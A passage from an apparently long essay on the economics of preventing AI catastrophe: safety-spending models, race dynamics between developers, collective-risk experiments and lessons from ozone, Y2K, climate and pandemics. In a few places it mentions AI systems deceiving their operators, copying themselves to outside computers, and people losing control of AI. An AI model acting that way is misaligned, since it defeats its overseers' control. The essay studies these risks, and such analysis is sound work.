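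The most likely cause is a unit mismatch in the March 2025 version. The model treats x as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. If both are measured in decades, the 4.23 in the worked example becomes 0.42. The first dollar of spending then buys only 42 cents' worth of protection, so the best level of spending at baseline is zero.

With the units corrected, large spending still makes sense at higher levels of risk. The right side of the condition is proportional to the initial risk, so for a ten-year period, a risk ten times as high exactly cancels the correction. An initial risk of 10% would justify spending 15.8% of GDP a year and one of 5% would justify 8.3%, but a risk below about 2.4% would justify nothing. The results of the simulations would fall too. The median answers in the survey of AI researchers would therefore still justify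 very large spending, but a risk of 1% would not.

That holds only if safety spending is as ineffective as the baseline assumes. A year of US GDP is roughly $28 trillion, and it seems pessimistic to assume that spending this much would remove only a quarter of the total risk. If 1% of a year's GDP could remove that much, the corrected model would recommend spending about 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years, even at an initial risk of 1%. In the United States, that is about $150 billion a year. The answer therefore depends most on the size of the risk and how much of it each dollar removes.

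### Nobody knows what a dollar of safety buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing danger. In his model, that productivity can determine whether a regulator can keep its promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how long AI development is delayed. In his main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator allows 30 months in total, so both promises look possible. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

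The 2.9-month figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on experiments. How much value customers would have to give up for safety is just as uncertain. If the figure is right, Gan finds that customers would lose at least 4.1% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years under any plan of the kind he studies. That minimum loss is 13% near the lowest productivity at which such a plan still works.

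*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates what share of consumption would be worth giving up every year, forever, to guarantee a good outcome from transformative AI. It finds that a planner would give up at least 10% even at risk levels as low as those suggested by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, about 1%. Actual safety spending is close to zero as a share of the world economy, and the paper calls the underinvestment "colossal". But no one can offer that guarantee, and safety measures that might fail are worth less, so the estimate doesn't show that spending 10% on them would be worthwhile.

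### A case for governments to spend more now

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, applies the same kind of analysis to specific measures. It counts only the near-term deaths of Americans, so that its argument does not depend on longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do today. If preventing the loss of all future generations matters overwhelmingly, governments should impose almost any sacrifice on people now living for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and voters would never accept that.

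They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics), they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley list measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together these lower the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the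 benefit goes to Americans alive today. With a reduction of half a percentage point, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. A higher value of life and a lower discount rate raise the ratio to more than twenty.

The weakest step is the assumed reduction in risk. The argument for it is that if we imagined a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about a $400 billion package that consists mostly of protection against pandemics and includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious values, $10 billion for AI is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. It is much easier to believe that safety work can achieve that reduction than that it deserves a sixth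 of GDP.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people will pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, or the extra wages they demand to accept them. Jones's short calculation applies that value to a risk a hundred times as large, but someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk. His full model partly accounts for this, because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it left. The problem is smaller for Shulman and Thornley, whose package changes each American's risk by only about 1 in 1,800, much closer to the risks used to estimate the value.

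### Why richer societies buy more safety

The right amount of safety also changes as a society grows richer. A second car adds less to a family's happiness than the first, but another year of life lets the family enjoy everything it owns. Suppose that satisfaction from consumption C is 1 − 1/C, where C = 1 is the level at which life is barely worth living. A year of life is then worth C − 1 times a year's consumption, which is one year's consumption at C = 2 and seven years' consumption at C = 8. So when consumption rises fourfold, from 2 to 8, the value of a year of life rises 28-fold, from 2 to 56.

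*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) used this effect to explain why Americans had spent a growing share of their income on health for half a century. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) extended it to dangerous technologies. When the value of life rises faster than consumption, a society may do best to grow more slowly than it could. Jones's research summary in NBER Reporter (2013) gives an example in which each new discovery carries a small chance of disaster. Once people are rich enough, it can be best to stop research altogether. If researchers can also invent things that save lives, they shift their efforts toward those inventions as society gets richer.

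*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this shift towards safety consistent with the data. But much health spending, such as on heart operations, benefits the person who pays. Rising health budgets therefore show that richer people want more safety for themselves, but are weaker evidence that they will pay to protect everyone.

### When risk rises and then falls

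Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether this growing demand for safety would be enough for humanity to survive. In their model, technology A grows at a steady rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger. (The symbols α and β do not mean what they meant in Jones's model.) Better technology makes the world more dangerous, and giving up consumption makes it safer. A third number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

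At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough that consumption matters a great deal, and the future they would be protecting is worth less than it will be later. The risk therefore rises as technology advances. Eventually safety becomes worth the lost consumption, so the planner gives up a growing share and the risk falls. Economists have found the same rise and fall in models of pollution and call it a Kuznets curve.

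Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible. In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe reaches about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall roughly 25 years from now, which leaves a 65% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe for good. They chose the parameters partly to make the curve easy to see, so the dates are not a forecast. Their formulas also imply that consumption grows by only 0.8% a year in the long run, rather than the 2% that technology would allow, because the rest of the potential growth is given up for safety.

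Safety spending can also fail to catch up. If β is no greater than α, a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety would still not become safer. If γ is less than 1, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the risk levels off instead of falling towards zero. Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and that chance keeps shrinking over longer periods. If γ = 1, the risk does fall, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. The central estimate of γ, taken from other economic research, is 1.5, which would be enough if β is greater than α. Aschenbrenner's earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* describes a similar failure, in which the danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy while safety research yields less and less.

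In the model, faster growth can make humanity safer overall if dangerous technologies already exist, because it shortens the dangerous period and makes people rich enough to pay for protection sooner. In the simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in their December 2025 revision that the growth rate that minimises the risk is typically above zero and may be high.

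This result does not show that faster AI progress is safer. If the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it, faster progress could raise or lower the risk. The result also concerns technology as a whole, and AI capability might advance quickly while the tools for controlling it do not improve. Finally, the extra demand for safety comes from wealth that people already have or confidently expect. If dangerous AI systems arrive before most of the wealth they could create, and voters do not expect that wealth, the demand for safety may come too late.

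### One planner and many people

The models of Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe what a single decision-maker who knows the risks and can commit everyone's money should do. They do not predict what companies, voters and governments will do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results assume the best possible policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse them. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a set of proposed extensions to the model, observes that reducing the risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so the world is unlikely to spend the right amount on it.

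Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety test costs a developer $1 billion and prevents $100 billion in expected harm, of which only $50 million would have fallen on the developer. A planner counting everyone's losses would order the test, but a developer that cared only about its own would skip it, even if the two agreed on every number. Jones thinks AI companies' decisions involve large externalities (harms to people other than the decision-makers) of this kind, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

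Countries face the same difficulty. Shulman and Thornley consider a hypothetical measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States to fund alone, because Americans would pay the full cost while most of the lives saved would be in other countries. If several countries shared the cost, each could receive benefits worth more than it paid.

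## Whether competitors would pay for safety

Because most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, a developer has a reason to stop testing sooner than society would want.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Each month of testing halves the remaining risk and costs the developer $100 million in lost sales. The developer would bear 1% of the damage from a disaster, and other people would bear the rest.

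| Month of testing | Risk left afterwards | Expected harm that month prevents | Developer's share of that harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 5% | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 3rd | 1.25% | $12.5 billion | $125 million |
| 4th | 0.63% | $6.25 billion | $63 million |
| 9th | 0.02% | $195 million | $2 million |
| 10th | 0.01% | $98 million | $1 million |

The developer stops after three months, because a fourth would cost it $100 million and save it only $63 million. Nine months would be best for society. Stopping at three leaves the system with 64 times the risk it would have had after nine.

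If this developer had a competitor that would win over its customers during the delay, each month of testing would cost it $1 billion. Even the first month would save it only $500 million, so it would do no testing. Society's reasons for wanting the tests would hardly change, because most of the developer's lost sales would go to its competitor.

### A race in which everyone fears the disaster

Competition can undermine safety even when the competitors would suffer the full effects of a disaster themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability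 s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that trusts only itself with powerful AI may act as though e were high, even if it does not hate its rivals.

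Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, the more capable team usually wins no matter what precautions it takes, but a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions when μ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

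With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing to its rival is worth 0.5, because its AI avoids disaster half the time, so the team gains 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

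Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, and would get 0.5 if both took full precautions. But if both did, either could gain by being slightly less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
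| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are useful for showing how the risk changes, but they don't estimate the real risk from AI, because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. The risk falls when teams mind less about losing, and it usually rises when more teams compete. But more teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

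Information makes the race more dangerous because the leader learns how close the runner-up is. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. The leader must limit its own safety level to Δ/e to keep the runner-up from undercutting it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. A leader far ahead can take full precautions.

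In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI teams knew effectively nothing even about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now publish benchmark scores with each new model, which brings them closer to the most informed case. As remedies, Armstrong and his co-authors suggested building trust between teams, merging projects, and steering research towards methods in which carelessness gives less of an advantage.

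### A race in which the firms can watch each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and never see how their rivals react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at any time and respond to each other. They found that rivals sometimes restrain themselves without a government forcing them to.

In the model, safety research and public institutions can cope with AI up to a certain level of capability, which rises at a steady rate. Firms can advance faster than this safe level rises. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows as that firm gets further above the safe level, and if development pauses, the risk continues until the safe level catches up. Before any disaster, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and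 less as its rival's does.

The outcome depends on how large the risk is:

- If it is low, both firms race forever.
- If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. A firm that slows down alone gains no safety, because its rival's system still sets the danger.
- If it is high, only restraint survives. A firm that found itself in front would rather stop than raise the danger further, so its rival can no longer assume that it will race whatever happens.

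A risk low enough for the firms to accept may still be too high for other people. Suppose the firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and 5% if both keep pace with safety, and that racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. By the model's formula, the firms prefer racing as long as that risk is below 5% a year. A risk of 4% a year adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade, which almost anyone outside the firms would want them to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about other people's losses.

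In the model, faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as quickly as the firms can. The model also treats safety progress as outside the firms' control. A firm can wait for the safe level to rise, but it cannot fund research that would raise it. The model therefore leaves out one reason firms may underspend on safety, which is that a rival would benefit from such research without paying for it.

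Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and his co-authors reach the opposite conclusion about information for a race with one irrevocable choice, where knowing that a rival is close tempts the leader to cut corners. In a longer race, a firm that can see its rival slow down has less reason to fear slowing down too. Openness about unreleased systems should therefore help if companies can still change course when they learn something alarming, and may do harm if they cannot.

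Competitors' willingness to pay for safety also depends on who an accident would harm. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a cost and move more slowly, as in Armstrong's model, but a careless developer endangers only itself. A careful rival can therefore let it rush ahead and hope it fails. This fits a company whose faulty product ruins its own reputation, but not a catastrophe that also destroys the careful company.

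People who favour a national race to AGI often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that description. It argues that racing adds to several risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes a country's opponents more likely to race. The last argument depends on rivals reacting to what they see, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. If a rival would race anyway, a country gains much less by holding back.

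### What people do when they share a risk

Real people are less calculating than the players in these models. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) used real money to test whether a group will pay enough to avoid a loss that would hit every member. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund per round. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

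Each member's fair share was €20. When the danger was 90%, members of a successful group that split the cost equally kept €20 each, while members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 each. But only about half the groups at that level of danger reached the target. Most groups failed overall, though failing was reasonable when the danger was 10%, because members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each.

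*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a repeat of the 90% game, with the same rules, in which every group reached the target. The two samples of players behaved so differently that a single success rate from such a game deserves little weight. Comparisons within one experiment, where only the rules change, are more reliable.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, made such a comparison with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and announced how much they meant to contribute, but neither was binding.

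Four versions of the game, with ten groups in each, differed in what the players knew:

| What players knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

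Cooperation held up when players were unsure how large the loss would be, but it collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold, the number of chips the group had to buy to avoid the loss. Only four of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Their members proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold and announced slightly larger contributions, but about four in five then bought less than they had announced. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as much as they had announced.

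### Why it matters where the danger begins

When ten players know that they need 150 chips and each plans to buy 15, one missing chip leaves the group short. A player who holds back a chip saves at most €1 and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat.

If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, a chip bought within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the chip's ordinary return adds 5 cents. An expensive chip costs €1, so each player does better by leaving the purchase to someone else, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together.

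The same arithmetic shows how precise the players' knowledge has to be. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, buying the last expensive chip pays for the individual only if

0.05 + 15/w ≥ 1

which means a range of about 16 chips or less. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and tested it by narrowing the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, summarise the results: 40% of groups avoided the loss when the range was 10 chips wide, and none did when it was 20, 30 or 100.

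AI has an uncertain threshold of the same kind. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that. A developer can be right that one more month of testing would probably make no difference, but the testing skipped across the whole industry can still add up to a serious danger.

The finding about the size of the loss is less useful for AI than it looks, because the players were unsure only whether they stood to lose €10 or €20, and either was well worth avoiding. Developers and officials disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, and those who doubt it have a much better excuse for not paying for safety than the players had.

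Hurlstone and colleagues then tested something close to a warning shot. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40, from which they could contribute over ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups given the wide range unexpectedly learned that the true range was narrower, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

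| What groups knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold $120 from the start | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the vague one did not do so reliably. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between three successes and seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that got the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though it would have cost each player $22.

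This suggests that warning shots are less useful than the most hopeful arguments about visible danger imply. An accident may prove that AI systems can deceive their operators without showing how close a catastrophe is, and it would then resemble the vague warning. Tests that measure how close systems are to a specific dangerous ability, such as copying themselves to outside computers and surviving there, might do more to change how much companies are willing to pay for safety.

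If nobody can locate the threshold, a treaty can give countries other reasons to join. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay out, or technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them. Either can make joining worthwhile even for a country that does not fear the catastrophe much. An AI treaty might allow only companies that pass certain safety tests to sell to member countries.

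In one important way, these experiments make cooperation easier than an AI race would, because they offer no prize for contributing least and finishing first. A player who contributes ends up with less money but does not give the others a commanding lead.

### Playing out the race

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, does include such a prize. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Two teams represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, teams choose their policies and divide their research effort among projects, and they may keep either decision secret. When a team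 deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll typically decides whether it is safe.

Most of the games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. When playing company heads, they often made the case for caution to the governments. But no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

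In the games, the companies usually put most of their research into capability, rushed to work on safety near the end, and tried to get governments to pay for it. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. If two teams each deploy a system with a 20% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 36%. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.

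In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would keep its word. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity would not. The facilitators thought cooperation had the best prospects when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns, and signed agreements with strict checks.

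*Intelligence Rising* is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' free-form actions, and later co-wrote the study from their recollections. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The finding that governments respond too slowly partly reflects the game's design, which makes companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early.

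The players also had little to lose, because the game ends the same day whatever happens. After spending an afternoon building a powerful AI, they may have wanted to see what it would do when switched on. This could explain much of their refusal to delay. Curiosity is a weaker explanation for the broken agreements, because a team that cheated was still trying to win.

### How companies differ from the players

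Executives may have billions at stake, while the students in these experiments played for the price of a meal. Larger stakes could make executives more careful, but executives also act for other people, which may make them less so. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* used a game like Milinski's to compare groups of six people playing for themselves with groups of six representatives, each playing for a group that watched. In the first game, 60% of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with 33% of the groups of representatives, who also contributed significantly less. The gap in contributions disappeared in the second and third games, so representatives may only need some practice, but a company racing to build the first powerful AI may not have the chance to practice.

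Liability gives a company some of the motive to prevent harm that it lacks when the harm falls on others. In the example at the start of this section, if a court made the developer pay for 10% of the damage instead of 1%, the developer would test for six months instead of three, cutting the remaining risk to about 0.16%. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so a disaster costing $10 trillion hurts a $100 billion company no more than one costing $100 billion. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability should therefore work best against accidents of moderate size, such as a faulty medical system or a large data leak.

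Customers can punish a company only for faults they can see. Employees are better placed because some of them know about problems the company has not made public. They would also suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, and a company that depends on a few hundred rare specialists cannot easily ignore them. Their influence weakens if they believe a less careful rival would hire them or overtake their employer. In Armstrong's terms, this belief amounts to high enmity.

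The most promising difference is that companies interact repeatedly and can make agreements, watch each other and retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh show that the prospect of a future race can lead firms to hold back now, because a firm that stops holding back loses the benefits of mutual restraint. Some experimental evidence suggests that talking also helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when their members could share their mood and expectations, although committed free riders did not respond.

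Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which the software made three poor players pay the maximum in the first three rounds while three rich ones paid nothing. Without communication, the groups stayed in this pattern. When players could announce their intended contributions, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and far more groups succeeded. Among AI developers, the equivalent might be for the leader to offer to slow down first, since slowing down would hurt it least. But everyone in that game knew the threshold, and when Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not know it, they mostly broke their word.

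Repeated contact also does less to keep companies cooperating if one of them believes its next system will put it permanently ahead, because that company has little to fear from retaliation. It would have the strongest reason to break an agreement just when the systems were most dangerous. An agreement that relied on retaliation alone could hold for years and then fail at that point, so companies would need a way to inspect each other's unreleased systems before any of them was that far ahead.

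## How societies responded to earlier hazards

The players in these games faced a danger for only an hour or an afternoon, while earlier hazards show how companies, voters and governments behave over decades, when they also have other things to worry about. We compare the cases by asking whether people could see the harm before it became irreversible, who paid for prevention, how long it took to get from a warning to serious action, and whether the effort lasted.

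| Hazard | Harm visible in time? | Who paid | From warning to action | Did the effort last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone loss | Yes | A few chemical companies and their customers | 13 years | Yes, and it grew stricter |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes, with a known date | Owners of the computers | Several years, before a fixed deadline | It could stop in 2000 |
| Climate change | Partly | Producers and users of energy everywhere | Decades, and still too little | Unevenly |
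| Pandemics | Yes, in smaller outbreaks | Mostly governments | More than five years from Covid-19 to a treaty, not yet in force | It fades between outbreaks |
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Plant owners and their customers | Nine months after a major accident | Mostly, with lapses |

### Two dangers that people dealt with

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. That ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the first ozone treaty, signed in Vienna in March 1985, required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers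 had settled what caused the thinning.

The Protocol at first required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete ban from 1996. Countries have now phased out over 99% of the substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

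Phasing out CFCs was fairly cheap for the companies that had to pay for it. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only a few percent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, one of the incentives Barrett and Dannenberg recommend when nobody knows where the danger begins. From 1990, richer countries helped pay poorer countries' costs.

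Countries kept up the effort, and in 2016 they extended it to HFCs, replacements that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the extension will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. But the Protocol still lets factories use ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, and more of these chemicals escape than experts expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. AI rules that exempt systems a company uses only internally could have a similar weakness.

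A successful response can look like a failure in a single year. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), found that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributed its size to unusually powerful winds circling Antarctica, and reported that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. A single year's count of AI incidents could similarly mislead people about whether safety rules are working.

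The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, came from programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and might treat 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner estimated worldwide spending at $300–600 billion. Very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was wasted. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy started late, spent much less and also had few problems. Defenders answer that these countries depended less on old computers and received software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere.

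The Y2K faults were real. US intelligence agencies lost data from some spy satellites for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Repairs to banks, power grids and telephone networks were probably worth making, while many smaller organisations could have waited and fixed what broke.

Schubert counted Y2K among the disasters that people wrongly expected others to do little to prevent, but it was unusually easy to respond to. Everyone knew the deadline, engineers understood the fault, and a company that repaired its computers mostly protected itself. A developer deciding whether to pay for AI safety has none of these advantages.

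### Two dangers that people only partly dealt with

Whoever pays to slow climate change gets only a tiny share of the benefit. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.5–4.5°C. Countries signed a first climate treaty in 1992, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Yet greenhouse gas emissions were still about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), a summary of the UN's latest assessment. That was too close to the 2024 figure to tell whether emissions had begun to fall. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully carrying out countries' pledges would lower that only to 2.6°C.

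The world has responded weakly to climate change, but it has not ignored it. In 2015 the UN projected roughly 3–3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. According to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026), 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade and 124 raised them. Much of the progress came from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which people buy whether or not they care about the climate. The AI equivalent would be safety methods that cost developers almost nothing or make the product better.

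The gap between countries' pledges and their policies seems to have narrowed lately, largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement and the UN stopped counting its pledge. Yet US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, according to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). AI companies could likewise improve their record of keeping safety promises by withdrawing the ones that are difficult to keep.

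Delay may also do less harm with climate change than with AI. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Over the same period, an AI time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow nearly 400-fold.

Pandemics do their harm within months, and smaller outbreaks give warning of larger ones. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws so that new tests could reach hospitals quickly, and it was testing for Covid-19 on a large scale within weeks. The United States used up about 85 million protective masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, never fully replaced them, and ran short in 2020.

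Even Covid-19 has not yet produced a working treaty. Countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). The United States took no part in the final talks, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The annex will settle how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the medical products developed from them. In May 2026, when the annex was due, negotiators asked for more time (WHO, 2026). Med Sens News gives the new deadline as May 2027, unless a special session deals with the annex sooner.

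Funding is also short. The assembly that adopted the agreement raised membership fees by 20% and approved a World Health Organization budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, down from the $5.3 billion the organisation first proposed. The approved budget, about $2.1 billion a year, covers all the organisation's work, from malaria to childbirth. In 2022 the organisation and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness alone needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding.

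### Why governments pay for the rescue

Part of the reason may lie with voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared what the US government spent on disasters in each of about 3,100 counties with how those counties voted in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending helped people after a disaster, for example by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending paid for things such as flood defences and emergency planning. In simplified form, they estimated

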